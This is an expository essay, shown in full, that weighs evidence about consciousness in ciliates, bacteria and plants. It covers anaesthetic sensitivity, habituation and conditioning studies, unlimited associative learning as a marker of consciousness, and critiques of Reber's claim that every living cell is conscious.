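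The antidepressant comparison defeats the inference from anaesthesia, but it doesn't show that plants are not conscious. Draguhn and colleagues also draw that conclusion, but they base it on the further claim that pain and consciousness require neurons and a brain. Baluška and Yokawa have no reason to accept that claim.

The best reply in favour of consciousness in plants and cells is that the shared targets are not a coincidence, because animals sense the world with electrical machinery that is older than nervous systems. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Sodium Channels Evolved Before Animals' Nervous Systems, Research Shows* (2011), the single-celled *Monosiga brevicollis* has genes for the kind of sodium channel that animal neurons use. Penn State (2024) reports that a major family of potassium channels also existed in single-celled organisms before animals evolved. If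 experience grew out of this machinery, a drug that disables the machinery in *Paramecium* may also be disabling a simple form of experience. Kelz and Mashour mention a theory of this kind, in which the first sensation was the flow of positive ions into a cell.

This reply makes a good case that sensing in cells and sensing in animals have a common origin. Its case about consciousness is weaker, because a trait can depend on something that evolved earlier without having been present from the start. *Monosiga* has the ion channels that nervous systems needed, but it has no nervous system, not even a small one. Likewise, human consciousness may depend on ion channels that existed for a billion years without any experience associated with them. Nick thinks the debate would be more fruitful if people distinguished "sensitive" from "sentient", since hardly anyone denies that plants are sensitive.

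Pregnanolone is another problem for the reply. It anaesthetises vertebrates but not the invertebrates that Oliver and colleagues tested, probably because those invertebrates lack the binding site it acts on in the GABA-A receptor. So a drug can anaesthetise a vertebrate without disabling the machinery that all cells share.

### Accounts based only on synapses

Anaesthetics disable *Paramecium* and *Tetrahymena*, which have no synapses, at doses not far from clinical ones. The drugs therefore cannot work only by changing how neurons communicate at synapses. A complete account of what they do must include their direct effects on channels, enzymes and other parts of the cell.

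The synaptic account could still be right about why *people* lose consciousness. Kelz and Mashour think that in animals with nervous systems, all the known molecular effects end up disrupting synapses. For example, a neuron with failing mitochondria has less energy for releasing neurotransmitters. But even in the brain, the drugs also act outside synapses. Hemmings and colleagues describe GABA receptors there that respond to the low background level of GABA around the neuron and help to explain why anaesthetics cause amnesia.

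Ether disrupts synapses and removes consciousness, but this isn't strong evidence for theories that consciousness requires synapses, because ether affects the same neurons in too many other ways. Drugs with fewer targets provide better evidence. When chemists replace propofol's hydroxyl group with a fluorine atom, the drug no longer binds to the GABA-A receptor and is no longer an anaesthetic.

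## Whether learning is evidence of consciousness

Jennings believed that people would credit an amoeba with feelings if it were large enough to be part of their daily lives. Tomasik reproduces an account of an amoeba that Jennings watched chase a rolling cyst in a circle for fifteen minutes, repeatedly trying to engulf it, until the cyst got away. If a dog did this with a ball, we would say that it wanted the ball, and Jennings thought we would say the same of a large amoeba on the same grounds.

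Inferring consciousness from learning is reasoning by analogy. Each of us knows that pain makes us pull away from heat and that hunger makes us look for food, so when another creature does these things, we infer that it has similar experiences. Learning seems to strengthen the analogy because people often learn from how an event felt. A child who has burned a hand, for example, keeps away from the stove. Some biologists of Jennings's time treated associative memory as a test of consciousness. Jennings disagreed because he thought physical processes could explain associative memory as well as they explain anything else in the body. He concluded that no observation could settle whether another organism is conscious.

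The best case for the analogy is that we have little other evidence about any creature that can't talk. Someone who rejects it completely has trouble explaining why they believe that dogs feel pain. But a dog also has a brain much like ours, whereas an amoeba resembles us mainly in its behaviour, and similar behaviour can have very different causes. Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020), in *Debunking a myth*, give the example of amoebae that find their way through mazes, which looks like foresight. The amoebae, like human cancer cells, break down the attractive chemical around them, which creates a gradient that they follow towards the chemical's source.

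### How much learning should change our minds

The analogy is easier to assess as a question about probabilities. Let *C* mean that an organism is conscious and *L* that it shows a certain kind of learning. Then

$$\frac{P(C \mid L)}{P(\text{not } C \mid L)} = \frac{P(L \mid C)}{P(L \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the learning is if the organism is conscious with how probable it is if the organism is not.

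Suppose someone starts out 1% confident that *Stentor* is conscious, which is odds of 1 to 99. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 would change the odds to 1.2 to 99, raising the probability to only about 1.2%. A ratio of 10 would raise it to about 9%, and a ratio of 99 would raise it to 50%. The 1% is only an illustration, and people who start with different probabilities can agree on the ratio but will reach different final probabilities.

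The likelihood ratio for a kind of learning is the probability that a conscious organism can learn that way, divided by the probability that a non-conscious organism can. The first probability can't exceed 1, so if half of all non-conscious organisms could learn that way, the ratio would be at most 2. For the ratio to reach 10, that kind of learning would have to occur in no more than a tenth of them. The strength of the evidence therefore depends mostly on how easily an organism without experiences could learn in the same way.

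Habituation seems very easy to produce without consciousness. Ignoring harmless taps gives *Stentor* more time to feed, so natural selection would favour it whether or not taps feel like anything. Ordinary cell chemistry can produce most of the hallmarks of habituation, and a simple electrical circuit has the two essential ones. A conscious *Stentor* would probably habituate, but so would a non-conscious one, so the ratio of the two probabilities is barely more than 1. Strong potentiation is harder to produce because it needs a second memory, but there is no obvious reason why a second memory would need experience when the first did not.

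Treating each hallmark as separate evidence would also be a mistake, because one mechanism may produce several of them. Five findings with a ratio of 1.2 each would have a combined ratio of about 2.5 if they were independent. But a cell that recovers after a rest and habituates faster to rapid taps may do both because of one leaky memory, in which case the second finding would add little to the first.

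### Learning in a severed spinal cord

Habituation does not need a brain even in mammals. Thompson and Spencer, who drew up the list of hallmarks, studied it in the leg reflexes of cats whose spinal cords had been disconnected from their brains.

The isolated spinal cord can also be conditioned. Mallatt and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment in which researchers cut rats' spinal cords in the upper back and began training a day later. They gave a mild shock to the leg just before a shock to the tail. The tail shock dulls the reflex that flicks the tail away from heat. After training, the leg shock alone slowed this reflex, so the cord had connected the two shocks.

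In other experiments, the cord showed instrumental learning. Whenever the leg drooped, an electrode attached to it dipped into salt water and completed a circuit, which shocked the leg and made it lift. Over time, the leg stayed up longer. Mallatt and colleagues point out that this learning was limited to one response and wasn't flexible. But it is at least as impressive as any learning that researchers have firmly established in a ciliate.

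The conclusion that these results show learning without consciousness depends on the assumption that the isolated cord is not conscious. Mallatt and colleagues adopt this assumption as the dominant view. People with a completely severed cord report no feeling below the injury, although their legs may still have reflexes. The experiments don't rule out that the cord has experiences of its own, which the person can't report because reports come from the brain. But anyone who claims it does needs a reason other than the cord's learning, because whether that learning indicates consciousness is what is in dispute.

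### Conditioning and awareness in humans

Humans can say what they noticed, so researchers have tested whether people can be conditioned without awareness. In a typical experiment, a tone comes before a puff of air to the eye, and people gradually start to blink at the tone. In *delay conditioning*, the tone is still playing when the puff arrives. In *trace conditioning*, the tone stops before the puff, often by half a second to a second, so the person has to connect the puff with a sound that has already ended.

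In the late 1990s the memory researchers Clark and Squire reported that people who hadn't noticed which tone predicted the puff still learned to blink at that tone in delay conditioning, but only those who had noticed learned in trace conditioning. *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation* reports that amnesic patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure needed for remembering events, also learned normally in delay conditioning but failed to learn in trace conditioning.

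Clark and Squire also tried to control awareness instead of just measuring it. *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning* describes how they gave some people a demanding second task to keep them from noticing the pattern and explained the pattern to others in advance. They concluded that awareness is critical for trace conditioning but not for delay conditioning.

Other researchers dispute this conclusion for delay conditioning. In *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning*, Lovibond reports an experiment with 166 people that disguised the connection between tone and puff. Those who became aware of the connection were much more likely to be conditioned, in both delay and trace conditioning. But *Awareness and differential eyeblink conditioning* reports that people could learn in delay conditioning without awareness when the two tones were easy to tell apart.

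Part of the trouble is that both measurements are unreliable. *Learning and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses Match Eyeblink Conditioning* notes that someone who knows a puff is coming may blink on purpose. This would make conditioning seem to depend on awareness more than it does. A questionnaire can have the opposite effect if people noticed the pattern but forgot it or couldn't put it into words.

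Studies of fear conditioning, in which the signal predicts something such as a shock or a loud noise, mostly find that awareness matters. According to *Contingency Awareness and Fear Conditioning* (2025), between 47% and 96% of people became aware of the connection, depending on the procedure, and only they showed conditioned responses. But the result may depend on which response researchers measure. In *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2014) repeated an earlier study that had found that sweating could be conditioned without awareness. The 16 people who were aware of the connection showed conditioned sweating, measured by the skin's electrical conductance, but the 18 who were unaware did not. The startle reflex could be conditioned without awareness, though.

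Some evidence suggests that trace conditioning doesn't require the kind of awareness that people can report. *Fishnition* cites examples of it in patients in a vegetative state and in people who saw only masked signals, and a 2012 study found it in people who were asleep. These cases don't prove that trace conditioning can occur without any experience, because sleepers may dream and some patients diagnosed as vegetative may be conscious.

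Most of these experiments test for awareness that the tone predicts the puff, which is more specific than consciousness. People who lack this awareness still hear the tone and feel the puff, so when they learn in delay conditioning, they are not learning without experience. Conditioning in the isolated spinal cord is better evidence that conditioning doesn't require consciousness, if the cord is not conscious.

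Recent results suggest that even simple instrumental learning requires awareness in humans, which raises the possibility that all human conditioning does. In *Living and Experiencing*, Jablonka and Ginsburg consider two explanations of these results. Such learning may indicate consciousness wherever it occurs, or consciousness may be so involved in what human brains do that it accompanies even simple learning, much as people feel themselves blink although blinking is a reflex. The spinal cord experiments favour the second explanation, because the cord learns from consequences without a brain.

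The best evidence for conditioning in *Paramecium* comes from delay conditioning, in which the shock begins while the vibration is still going. Delay conditioning is the simpler of the two procedures, and there is more evidence that it can occur without awareness. As evidence of consciousness, it probably has a likelihood ratio only a little above 1, and doubts about the experiment reduce the ratio further. Suppose 60% of conscious organisms and 40% of non-conscious ones could be conditioned in this way, a ratio of 1.5. Suppose also that experimenters would report success with 80% of the organisms that can learn and, by mistake, with 20% of those that can't. A reported success would then have a ratio of 0.56/0.44, or about 1.3.

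### Unlimited associative learning

Unlimited associative learning, a more demanding kind of learning proposed by Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, might have a much higher ratio. An organism capable of it can connect so many different stimuli and actions that it could never form all the possible associations in its lifetime. In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) model their argument on research into the origin of life. Biologists don't agree on a definition of life, but they can still use open-ended heredity, such as that based on DNA, as a sign of it, because they can agree that such heredity could not have arisen without living things.

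The argument for consciousness has two steps. Birch and colleagues first list eight capacities that they think are together enough for consciousness in a living organism:

- making information available throughout the system
- binding features into whole objects
- selective attention
- representing the world and the body
- integrating information over time
- evaluating things as good or bad
- acting through a body
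- distinguishing the self from everything else

They then argue that unlimited associative learning requires all eight. To learn that a buzzing black-and-yellow insect stings, for instance, an animal has to combine the colours and sound into one object and pick it out from the background. If both steps are right, an organism that evolved this kind of learning is conscious.

They identify five features that distinguish it from simpler associative learning. The table compares these with what researchers have found in ciliates.

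| Feature | What the organism can do | Evidence in ciliates |
|---|---|---|
| Compound stimuli | Learn about a combination of features, such as a pattern with a smell | None |
| Novel stimuli | Learn about a signal that had no significance for it before | Some: untrained *Paramecium* rarely reacted to the vibration |
| Second-order conditioning | Learn that one signal predicts another signal, and so build up chains | None |
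| Trace conditioning | Learn across a gap between the signal and the event | Uncertain: a weak tap one second before a strong one in *Stentor* |
| Revaluation | Change its response quickly when the value of something changes | Weak: *Paramecium* stopped responding when the shocks stopped |

The *Stentor* result is the most interesting, because the weak tap ends before the strong one comes. If the cells learned to connect the two, and did not just become more responsive to taps in general, they would seem capable of trace conditioning. But the weak tap might leave extra calcium in the cell for a second or so, so its effect could still be present when the strong tap came. Birch and colleagues raise a similar doubt about flies and bees that learn about smells, because it is hard to be sure the smell has gone before the reward or punishment arrives.

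The weak tap is also a poor example of a novel signal, because it made some untrained cells contract and differs from the strong tap mainly in force. The vibration in the *Paramecium* experiment was closer to neutral, but it was a single, simple stimulus.

*Paramecium* stopped responding to the vibration gradually, which shows only that it can update an association through further training. A stronger test of revaluation would change the value of the event separately. For example, an experimenter could train cells to approach a wire that signals food, feed them until they ignored food, and then offer them the bare wire. If they ignored the wire at once, without further training, they would be using the food's current value to decide how to respond to it.

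No single-celled organism has shown all, or even most, of the abilities that make up unlimited associative learning. So even if unlimited associative learning has a likelihood ratio in the hundreds as evidence of consciousness, it doesn't currently raise the probability that ciliates are conscious.

### Is the marker any good?

Critics have disputed both steps of the argument. Masciari and Carruthers accept that humans have all eight capacities and are conscious, but deny that researchers agree on how far each capacity could be simplified and still be enough for consciousness. In *The learning-consciousness connection* (2021), Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka reply that we can set aside whatever humans seem able to lose while remaining conscious. For instance, people who have recovered from aphasia report that they were conscious while they had no language. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka argue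 that something like their eight capacities remains after we set aside language, planning and inner speech, and that this is still enough for consciousness.

That reply supports simplifying human minds to roughly the level of other animals, but gives no clear stopping point. If the definitions are simple enough, ciliates already have some of the eight capacities. Jennings noticed that a *Paramecium* in contact with a solid object may ignore heat or chemicals that would normally make it retreat, and he regarded this as the outward form of attention. If that counts as selective attention, having the capacity is weak evidence of consciousness. Otherwise, the theory needs a criterion for how much more is required.

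Others think the marker is too closely modelled on animals. As Birch and colleagues acknowledge, only humans can report their experiences, so the link between unlimited associative learning and consciousness can be tested only in humans. They predict, for example, that people cannot learn in this way about images that masking keeps out of consciousness. Confirming this prediction would support the marker in humans and, less strongly, in animals with similar brains. It would provide much less evidence about an organism that learned through chemistry inside one cell.

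In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, Joseph Gottlieb (2024) argues that this marker of consciousness depends more on particular theories than its supporters admit. He considers trace conditioning, which plausibly requires information to be available to many parts of the mind at once. If consciousness is this kind of availability, trace conditioning is good evidence of consciousness. But some theories identify consciousness with feedback between sensory areas, or with an organism's awareness of its own mental states. Gottlieb argues that on most of these theories, consciousness does not explain the learning, so the learning is not good evidence of consciousness.

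Gottlieb also thinks a likelihood ratio above 1 is too low a bar for evidence. He thinks good evidence should make a hypothesis more likely than not, and that there should probably be an explanatory connection between the evidence and the hypothesis. For example, a man who takes his wife's contraceptive pills will almost certainly not become pregnant, but the pills aren't the reason. By this standard, habituation isn't evidence that *Stentor* is conscious, even if it raises the probability from 1% to 1.2%. This is partly a disagreement about how to use the word "evidence", but it is reasonable to expect anyone who cites learning as evidence of consciousness to explain what experience contributes to learning.

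### What a missing marker tells us

Unlimited associative learning is meant to identify conscious organisms, not to rule out consciousness in others. Jon Mallatt urged its supporters to be bolder and say that animals without internal maps of the world and their own bodies are not serious candidates for consciousness. Birch and colleagues declined, partly because they hope to win agreement from people who hold different theories.

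If the presence of a marker makes consciousness more likely, its absence must make consciousness less likely, but the effect can be small. Suppose that 30% of conscious organisms and 1% of non-conscious ones have unlimited associative learning. Finding it in an organism multiplies the odds of consciousness by 30. Establishing that an organism lacks it multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.99, or about 0.7, which lowers a probability of 1% only to about 0.7%. If 90% of conscious organisms had it, its absence would lower the same probability to about 0.1%. We don't know which case is closer to the truth, because we don't know how many conscious organisms have simpler minds.

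We also haven't established that ciliates lack it. To test for second-order conditioning in *Paramecium*, an experimenter could train a cell to recoil at a vibration, then pair a flash of light with the vibration alone and see whether the cell began to recoil at the light. To test for compound learning, they could give a shock only when light and vibration came together. Both experiments would need controls for sensitisation, and a failure might only mean that the cell is bad at connecting light with vibration. I suspect most such experiments would fail, but even failures would tell us more than we know now.

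Even for familiar animals, the evidence is incomplete. Rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish have shown several of the five abilities, but in separate experiments. In 2020 Birch and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether any of these animals could learn through second-order trace conditioning with compound stimuli. They think the animals probably have all five abilities because the underlying mechanisms overlap, which makes a species with one ability more likely to have the others. But the pond snail *Lymnaea* has shown second-order conditioning of simple tastes, and Ginsburg and Jablonka tentatively place snails among the animals without unlimited associative learning. If *Stentor* turned out to be capable of trace conditioning but none of the other four, that would be another sign that an organism can have some of the abilities without the rest.

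Jablonka and Ginsburg go further towards a negative conclusion than the joint papers do. They accept that ciliates learn, and that very limited associative learning could occur in single cells, but consider single-celled organisms "unlikely to be sentient" because these organisms show nothing like the organisation that unlimited associative learning requires. This argument is stronger than one based only on the missing experiments, but it still assumes that there is no simpler route to consciousness. They also say that their view could change because there are "alarming gaps" in what is known.

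### Birch on markers and organisms without nervous systems

The philosopher Jonathan Birch has also developed a more cautious way to use markers, which doesn't treat any one ability as sufficient. As Gottlieb describes it, Birch assumes only that a group of mental abilities is easier to use when a stimulus is perceived consciously than when it is perceived unconsciously. These abilities include trace conditioning and quickly reversing what one has learned when a signal's meaning changes. Birch compares them to the symptoms of a disease. One symptom may have many causes, but several that tend to occur together make the diagnosis more likely.

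On this approach, habituation in *Stentor* is compatible with consciousness, but habituation is so common without consciousness that it is hardly evidence for it. Conditioning in *Paramecium* would add little unless the organism also showed more of the group of abilities. Birch's assumption is also hard to apply to a ciliate because it concerns the difference between conscious and unconscious perception. In humans, researchers can mask an image to prevent conscious perception of it and check which abilities are lost. Nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a *Paramecium*, or whether it has two ways of processing a stimulus to compare.

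In joint work, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka take a similar view of organisms without nervous systems. In their 2021 reply, they accept that ciliates can habituate and that simple learning in single cells is easy to model. They discuss consciousness mainly in connection with plants, where they find no evidence of unlimited associative learning or of the processes behind it. One study had reported that pea plants could learn an association, but an attempt to replicate it failed, and they say that even a successful result would have been too limited to meet their criterion. They don't rule out plant consciousness, but they see no positive evidence for it. By the same standard, a ciliate could be conscious, but the learning found so far gives us little reason to think so.

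## The claim that every living cell is conscious

The psychologist Arthur Reber thinks that every living cell, including *Stentor*, is conscious. He first proposed this theory, the cellular basis of consciousness (CBC), in 1997. He revived it in *Caterpillars, consciousness and the origins of mind* (Reber, 2016), where he traced it to a caterpillar he had watched eating his basil plant. The caterpillar seemed to decide where to bite next, and he came to believe that it had a mind. He argued that bacteria have minds too.

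Reber's view of which cells are conscious has changed. In 2016 he required flexible cell walls, sensitivity to the surroundings and the ability to move, which excluded plants and fungi. But many bacteria have stiff walls and many can't swim, so these criteria seem to exclude a lot of the cells he had in mind. By 2023 he was working with František Baluška, who had defended plant consciousness against Draguhn and colleagues. That year Reber, Baluška and Miller set out the theory in a book, *The Sentient Cell*. In *The CBC theory and its entailments*, a paper in *EMBO Reports*, Reber, Miller and colleagues hold that all living things, including plants, are conscious and that nothing else is.

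Reber believes these experiences can be unpleasant. In 2016 he wrote that every organism feels pain, which he takes to be its experience of tissue damage. According to the 2023 paper, each cell must also "know that it knows" and know that others know in order to cooperate in a body. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, reply that experiments have found this ability only in humans, apes, monkeys, dolphins and crows. Cells can cooperate by exchanging chemical signals, without knowing anything about what other cells know.

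According to the 2023 paper, a conscious cell needs a membrane around it, a cell-wide system that takes in and assesses information (the "senome"), and memories it can retrieve and use. *Paramecium* arguably has all three. But a sealed device with sensors and a memory chip has something similar, and Reber and colleagues do not explain why these features produce experience only in living things.

Baluška, Miller and Reber (2021), in *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*, propose a mechanism for cellular consciousness in which receptors, channels and pumps in the membrane generate a field, and vibrating fibres of the cytoskeleton, including microtubules, add to it. They call the membrane the cell's primary "nanobrain" and say that cells with a nucleus have a second, made up of the surface of the nucleus and the structure that organises the microtubules. They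 think the two nanobrains come from two ancient cells that merged.

Membrane channels exist, but the proposal does not explain why a field in a cell would feel like anything to the cell, or how to tell a cell that feels it from one that does not.

### The argument from complex behaviour

Reber and his colleagues give three main arguments for the theory. One starts from what bacteria can do:

1. Bacteria navigate, remember, anticipate events and cooperate.
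2. Unconscious mechanisms could not produce all of this behaviour.
3. Therefore, bacteria are conscious.

To support the second premise, Reber and colleagues call the alternative "simply inconceivable". They think that without consciousness, each ability would have had to evolve independently, whereas a conscious cell could have had them all from the start. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that they know of no theory of the origin of life in which the parts of a cell evolved separately. A cell's metabolism, membrane and hereditary molecules evolved together and depend on one another, and this doesn't require the cell to feel anything.

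Navigation is a good test of the premise because biologists know in detail how bacteria do it. Woodruff (2016), in *Bacteria and the cellular basis of consciousness*, describes the steps. A receptor in the membrane detects a chemical outside the cell. A protein called CheW carries the signal from the receptor to a second protein, CheA, which activates a third, CheY. CheY then moves to the motor that turns the flagellum, the bacterium's propeller, and affects which way the flagellum rotates.

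In *E. coli*, one direction of rotation drives the cell forwards and the other makes it tumble into a new heading. Food makes the chain of proteins less active, so the cell tumbles less. The cell also slowly adds or removes chemical tags on the receptor, so the tags reflect how much food there was a few seconds earlier. If there is more food now, the cell keeps going. Robinson and colleagues point out that a fairly simple set of differential equations describes the whole process.

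Woodruff concludes that bacterial navigation can be fully explained without sentience. This is a good objection to using navigation as evidence of consciousness, because the proteins would steer the cell to food whether or not it felt anything. But it doesn't show that bacteria feel nothing. A complete account of the human brain might also explain everything people do in terms of ion channels and synapses, and people would still be conscious.

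Reber thinks that consciousness is a biological feature of the cell, so his claim doesn't require the cell to do anything that chemistry can't explain. But he still needs some other reason to believe that the cell is conscious. We have such a reason in the human case, because each of us knows our own experience.

Other critics complained that the 2016 article offered too little evidence. Reber (2018), in *Sentient plants?*, accepted this and listed several studies of bacteria. In one, from 2009, *E. coli* repeatedly received the sugar lactose followed by maltose, and came to prepare for the maltose. When the researchers presented maltose first, the cells did not adapt in this way. Reber took this to show that they had learned the pairing and had not just become more responsive.

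But a cell that can learn which sugar comes first should also be able to learn the reverse order. A one-way response fits better with how Robinson and colleagues explain anticipation in bacteria. If two conditions often occur together, natural selection favours mutations that link the responses to them. The lineage then adapts over many generations without any individual cell learning.

In another study, bacteria exposed to a dose of concentrated salt survived a second dose better than their genetically identical daughter cells did. The effect lasted up to two hours. Reber describes this as a "mental representation" of past events, but protective molecules left over from the first dose might produce the same effect.

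Reber also argues that a bacterium without awareness could not cope with constantly changing food, temperature and toxins. A bacterium does have to detect and respond to these changes, but Mallatt and colleagues object that CBC's supporters treat cells as either rigidly hard-wired or conscious, when ordinary cell chemistry can be flexible without being conscious. *The need for a new perspective on decision-making in bacteria* (2025) contrasts CBC with the critics' view that identical bacteria behave differently because of chance differences in their proteins.

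### The argument from evolutionary continuity

Reber's second argument is about ancestry:

1. Evolution builds complex traits on simpler ones and rarely discards useful ones.
2. Human consciousness is a complex trait that evolved.
3. Therefore, simpler forms of consciousness go back to the first cells.

Biologists already reason this way about other abilities. They have learned about human memory by studying sea slugs, and about vision by studying the simple eyes of crabs and starfish. Reber asks why consciousness should be different.

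The premises show only that consciousness developed from something simpler, which need not have been conscious, just as ion channels existed before nervous systems. Reber and colleagues themselves point out that flight had precursors in ancient bacteria, which could not fly.

Mallatt and Todd Feinberg similarly object that new features often appear in evolution, and that consciousness could be one that arose in the nervous systems of early vertebrates and arthropods. Key is harsher in *Cellular basis of consciousness*, saying that the theory rests on false premises and a misunderstanding of evolutionary theory.

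Reber compared evolution to a pyramid, with old, simple traits at the base. Mallatt and Feinberg took this to mean that evolution moves in a straight line from simple to complex. Reber replied that he meant only that later traits build on earlier ones, which is fair but leaves open whether consciousness belongs at the base or higher up. Broude (2016), in *Still wondering how flesh can feel*, argues that continuity of mind needs a defence, and that Reber makes this continuity easier to believe by playing down the differences between species.

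Woodruff looked for continuity in the genes. Hox genes, for example, control the development of body segments in animals from flies to humans. He found no comparable continuity in the genes behind bacterial navigation, which counts against tracing human sensation back to that system. Reber could still look for continuity elsewhere, such as in ion channels.

Plants pose a problem for the argument. If evolution rarely discards useful traits, plants should have inherited consciousness from their single-celled ancestors. In 2018 Reber was agnostic about whether they had, suggesting that awareness uses a lot of energy, so an organism that stays in one place might have lost it. But if a whole kingdom could lose consciousness, evolutionary continuity can't show that every living thing has it. The 2023 paper counts plants as conscious, partly because anaesthetics affect them.

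### The emergentist's dilemma

Reber's third argument is that other theories need something close to a miracle:

1. If consciousness began with brains, then at some point conscious animals evolved from ancestors that had no experience at all.
2. Nobody has explained how neurons could have brought this about.
3. If the first cells were conscious, there is no such step to explain.
4. Therefore, we should prefer the theory that the first cells were conscious.

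He calls this the emergentist's dilemma. It is probably his best argument, because the second premise is true. But the third premise is false, since consciousness would still have had to arise when chemistry became life. In 2016 Reber conceded that his theory also needs a miracle, though "a very small one", and the 2023 paper accepts that CBC has a dilemma of its own. The psychologist Velmans argues that treating consciousness as basic, as physics treats matter and energy, may be the only way to avoid a miraculous beginning.

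Reber thinks consciousness is easier to explain in a cell than in a brain because a cell is much simpler. He expects research on the origin of life to explain how the first cells became sentient. A cell has fewer parts to study, but the step from no experience to some experience seems just as hard to explain in a bacterium as in a worm. Jablonka and Ginsburg add that none of the current theories of life's origin involve feeling, and that those who claim cells are conscious seem reluctant to engage with these theories.

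The "hard problem" is the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the question of why physical processes come with experience. Reber says the problem results from a category error, because people treat the mind as something added to an organism when it is an inherent part of organic form. In *No help on the hard problem*, Ball (2016) grants for the sake of argument that bacteria are conscious, then asks why they feel the way they do, or any way at all.

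Ball points out that philosophers have identified conscious states with brain states since the 1950s, yet the hard problem remained. We can see how many H₂O molecules together would have the familiar features of water, but it is much harder to see how a flexible wall, sensitivity and movement could amount to a feeling. Safina (2016), in *Reber's caterpillar offers no help*, says Reber "merely kicks the can" from brains to cells.

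In his first reply to the commentaries, Reber said that CBC resolves the hard problem by turning the search for the chemical basis of sentience away from human consciousness. Ball thinks that simple organisms may be a good place to look for clues, so he could accept much of this as advice about research, but such advice does not itself resolve the hard problem.

Those who think consciousness began with brains can also reply to the dilemma. According to *Neurobiological emergentism* (2025), sensing arose early and needs no nervous system, while sentience was a separate, later development. Safina cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that consciousness emerged gradually, through partial cases. If so, there may never have been a fully conscious animal whose parents felt nothing. But nobody has explained how the transition happened. The dilemma therefore gives little reason to prefer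 either side.

Robinson and colleagues conclude that no empirical evidence supports CBC. Reber argued in 2018 that his critics also have a burden of proof, and must give a principled reason why experience needs a nervous system. Robinson and colleagues do cite evidence that damage to certain brain regions can remove consciousness and that electrical stimulation of them can produce sensations. This shows that human consciousness depends on the brain, but not that other organisms couldn't be conscious in some other way.

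However, Reber and colleagues also describe consciousness as "unsuited to outside measurement". If so, it is hard to see what observation could support their theory over its rivals. Supporters continue to develop the theory. For example, *On the origin of Earth's Universal BioConsciousness* (2026) dates consciousness to the first cells, about 3.8 billion years ago.

### Panpsychism, enactivism and cognition without experience

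CBC is a form of biopsychism, the view that all organisms feel. Thompson's *Biopsychism, Minimal Life, and Sentience* traces the term to the biologist Ernst Haeckel, who in 1892 distinguished biopsychism from panpsychism, the view that all matter has a soul, and from zoopsychism, which limits real mental life to higher animals. Biological naturalism is more cautious than CBC. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* defines it as the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them.

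| View | Is an electron conscious? | Is *Paramecium*? | Is a dog? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panpsychism | Yes | Yes, or at least its particles are | Yes |
| Biopsychism, including CBC | No | Yes | Yes |
| Biological naturalism | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Zoopsychism | No | No | Yes |

Enactivists argue more carefully from life to mind. On their view, a living thing has to keep itself going, so some things are good or bad for it. Sugar is good for a bacterium, for example, while nothing is good or bad for a stone. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, Thompson (2022) asks whether this means that the bacterium feels anything. He finds a plausible case that it does, but also a gap between responding to what is good or bad and feeling pleasure or displeasure. He considers the case that only animals are sentient inconclusive too.

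Thompson asked why there couldn't be organisms that have purposes and respond to what helps or harms them, but feel nothing. His question was partly a challenge to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who linked life with inner experience. Jablonka and Ginsburg think that Jonas can't answer it, because he assumes that an organism must feel whatever matters to it.

Other researchers attribute cognition to cells without making claims about experience. Pamela Lyon, for instance, attributes cognition to bacteria because they process information in sophisticated ways. The biologist Michael Levin says in an IAI TV interview, *Michael Levin*, that his group has found memory and learning in cells and tissues. He also describes xenobots, small clusters of skin cells from frog embryos that swim with cilia, react to sound, and push loose cells into piles that become new xenobots.

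Levin hopes to treat injuries and cancer by communicating goals to groups of cells. This could work whether or not the cells feel anything. He talks about minds outside the brain, but *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* (2025) notes that he and his collaborators don't claim to have proved that cells are conscious. In *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* (2024), Damasio and Damasio hold that single cells and plants sense and respond without consciousness.

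Reber and colleagues regard such distinctions as a matter of labels, and use "sentience", "cognition" and "consciousness" as loose synonyms. *The Cellular Turn in Philosophy* goes further, following Miller in using "consciousness", "intelligence" and "life" for distributed information processing and adaptive decision-making. Few would dispute that cells are conscious in that sense. But it doesn't follow that a bacterium feels pain, which is the claim the critics reject.

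An organism has a boundary, acts on its surroundings, and can react differently to changes it causes and changes from outside. Jablonka and Ginsburg suspect that some of the confusion comes from the lack of a word for this. They call it being a subject, and think an organism can be a subject without having any mental states. If people who say every cell is conscious mean only being a subject by "sentience", the two sides may disagree less than they seem to.

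### Conscious cells inside a body

A neuron kept alive in a dish still has a membrane, fires action potentials and changes with experience. CBC implies that it is conscious, and that it was conscious in the brain it came from. The theory is at least consistent, because it treats neurons like other cells. Masi (2023), reviewing a paper that locates human experience in individual neurons, asks what neurons have that other cells lack. This question is a problem for anyone who thinks a single neuron is conscious and a *Paramecium* is not. It is less of a problem for those who think consciousness requires a network, since they can deny that either cell is conscious.

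A white blood cell chasing a bacterium behaves much like the amoeba that Jennings watched. Anyone who thinks the amoeba's chase shows that it is conscious should say the same of the white blood cell. A person feels nothing when one of their white blood cells catches a bacterium, but this doesn't refute CBC, because the cell could have experiences that the person does not share.

The same point weakens an objection that Robinson and colleagues report. Human nervous systems do a lot unconsciously, including reflexes and the processing of hidden images, and some critics say this would be impossible if every neuron were conscious. But a process that is unconscious for the person might still involve experience in the cells.

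CBC has to explain how one person's experience arises from trillions of conscious cells. Reber and colleagues say that a human mind is an aggregation of these cells. Baluška and colleagues suggest that each cell has a field of information, and that these fields overlap to form a shared one, which they call the N-space episenome. They argue that cells couldn't coordinate without something like it.

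Coordination alone does not seem to be enough for a single mind, though. Heart cells beat together because electrical signals pass between them, but few people think the heart has a mind of its own. Panpsychists face a similar difficulty, known as the combination problem, in explaining how the experiences of particles could add up to a person's experience.

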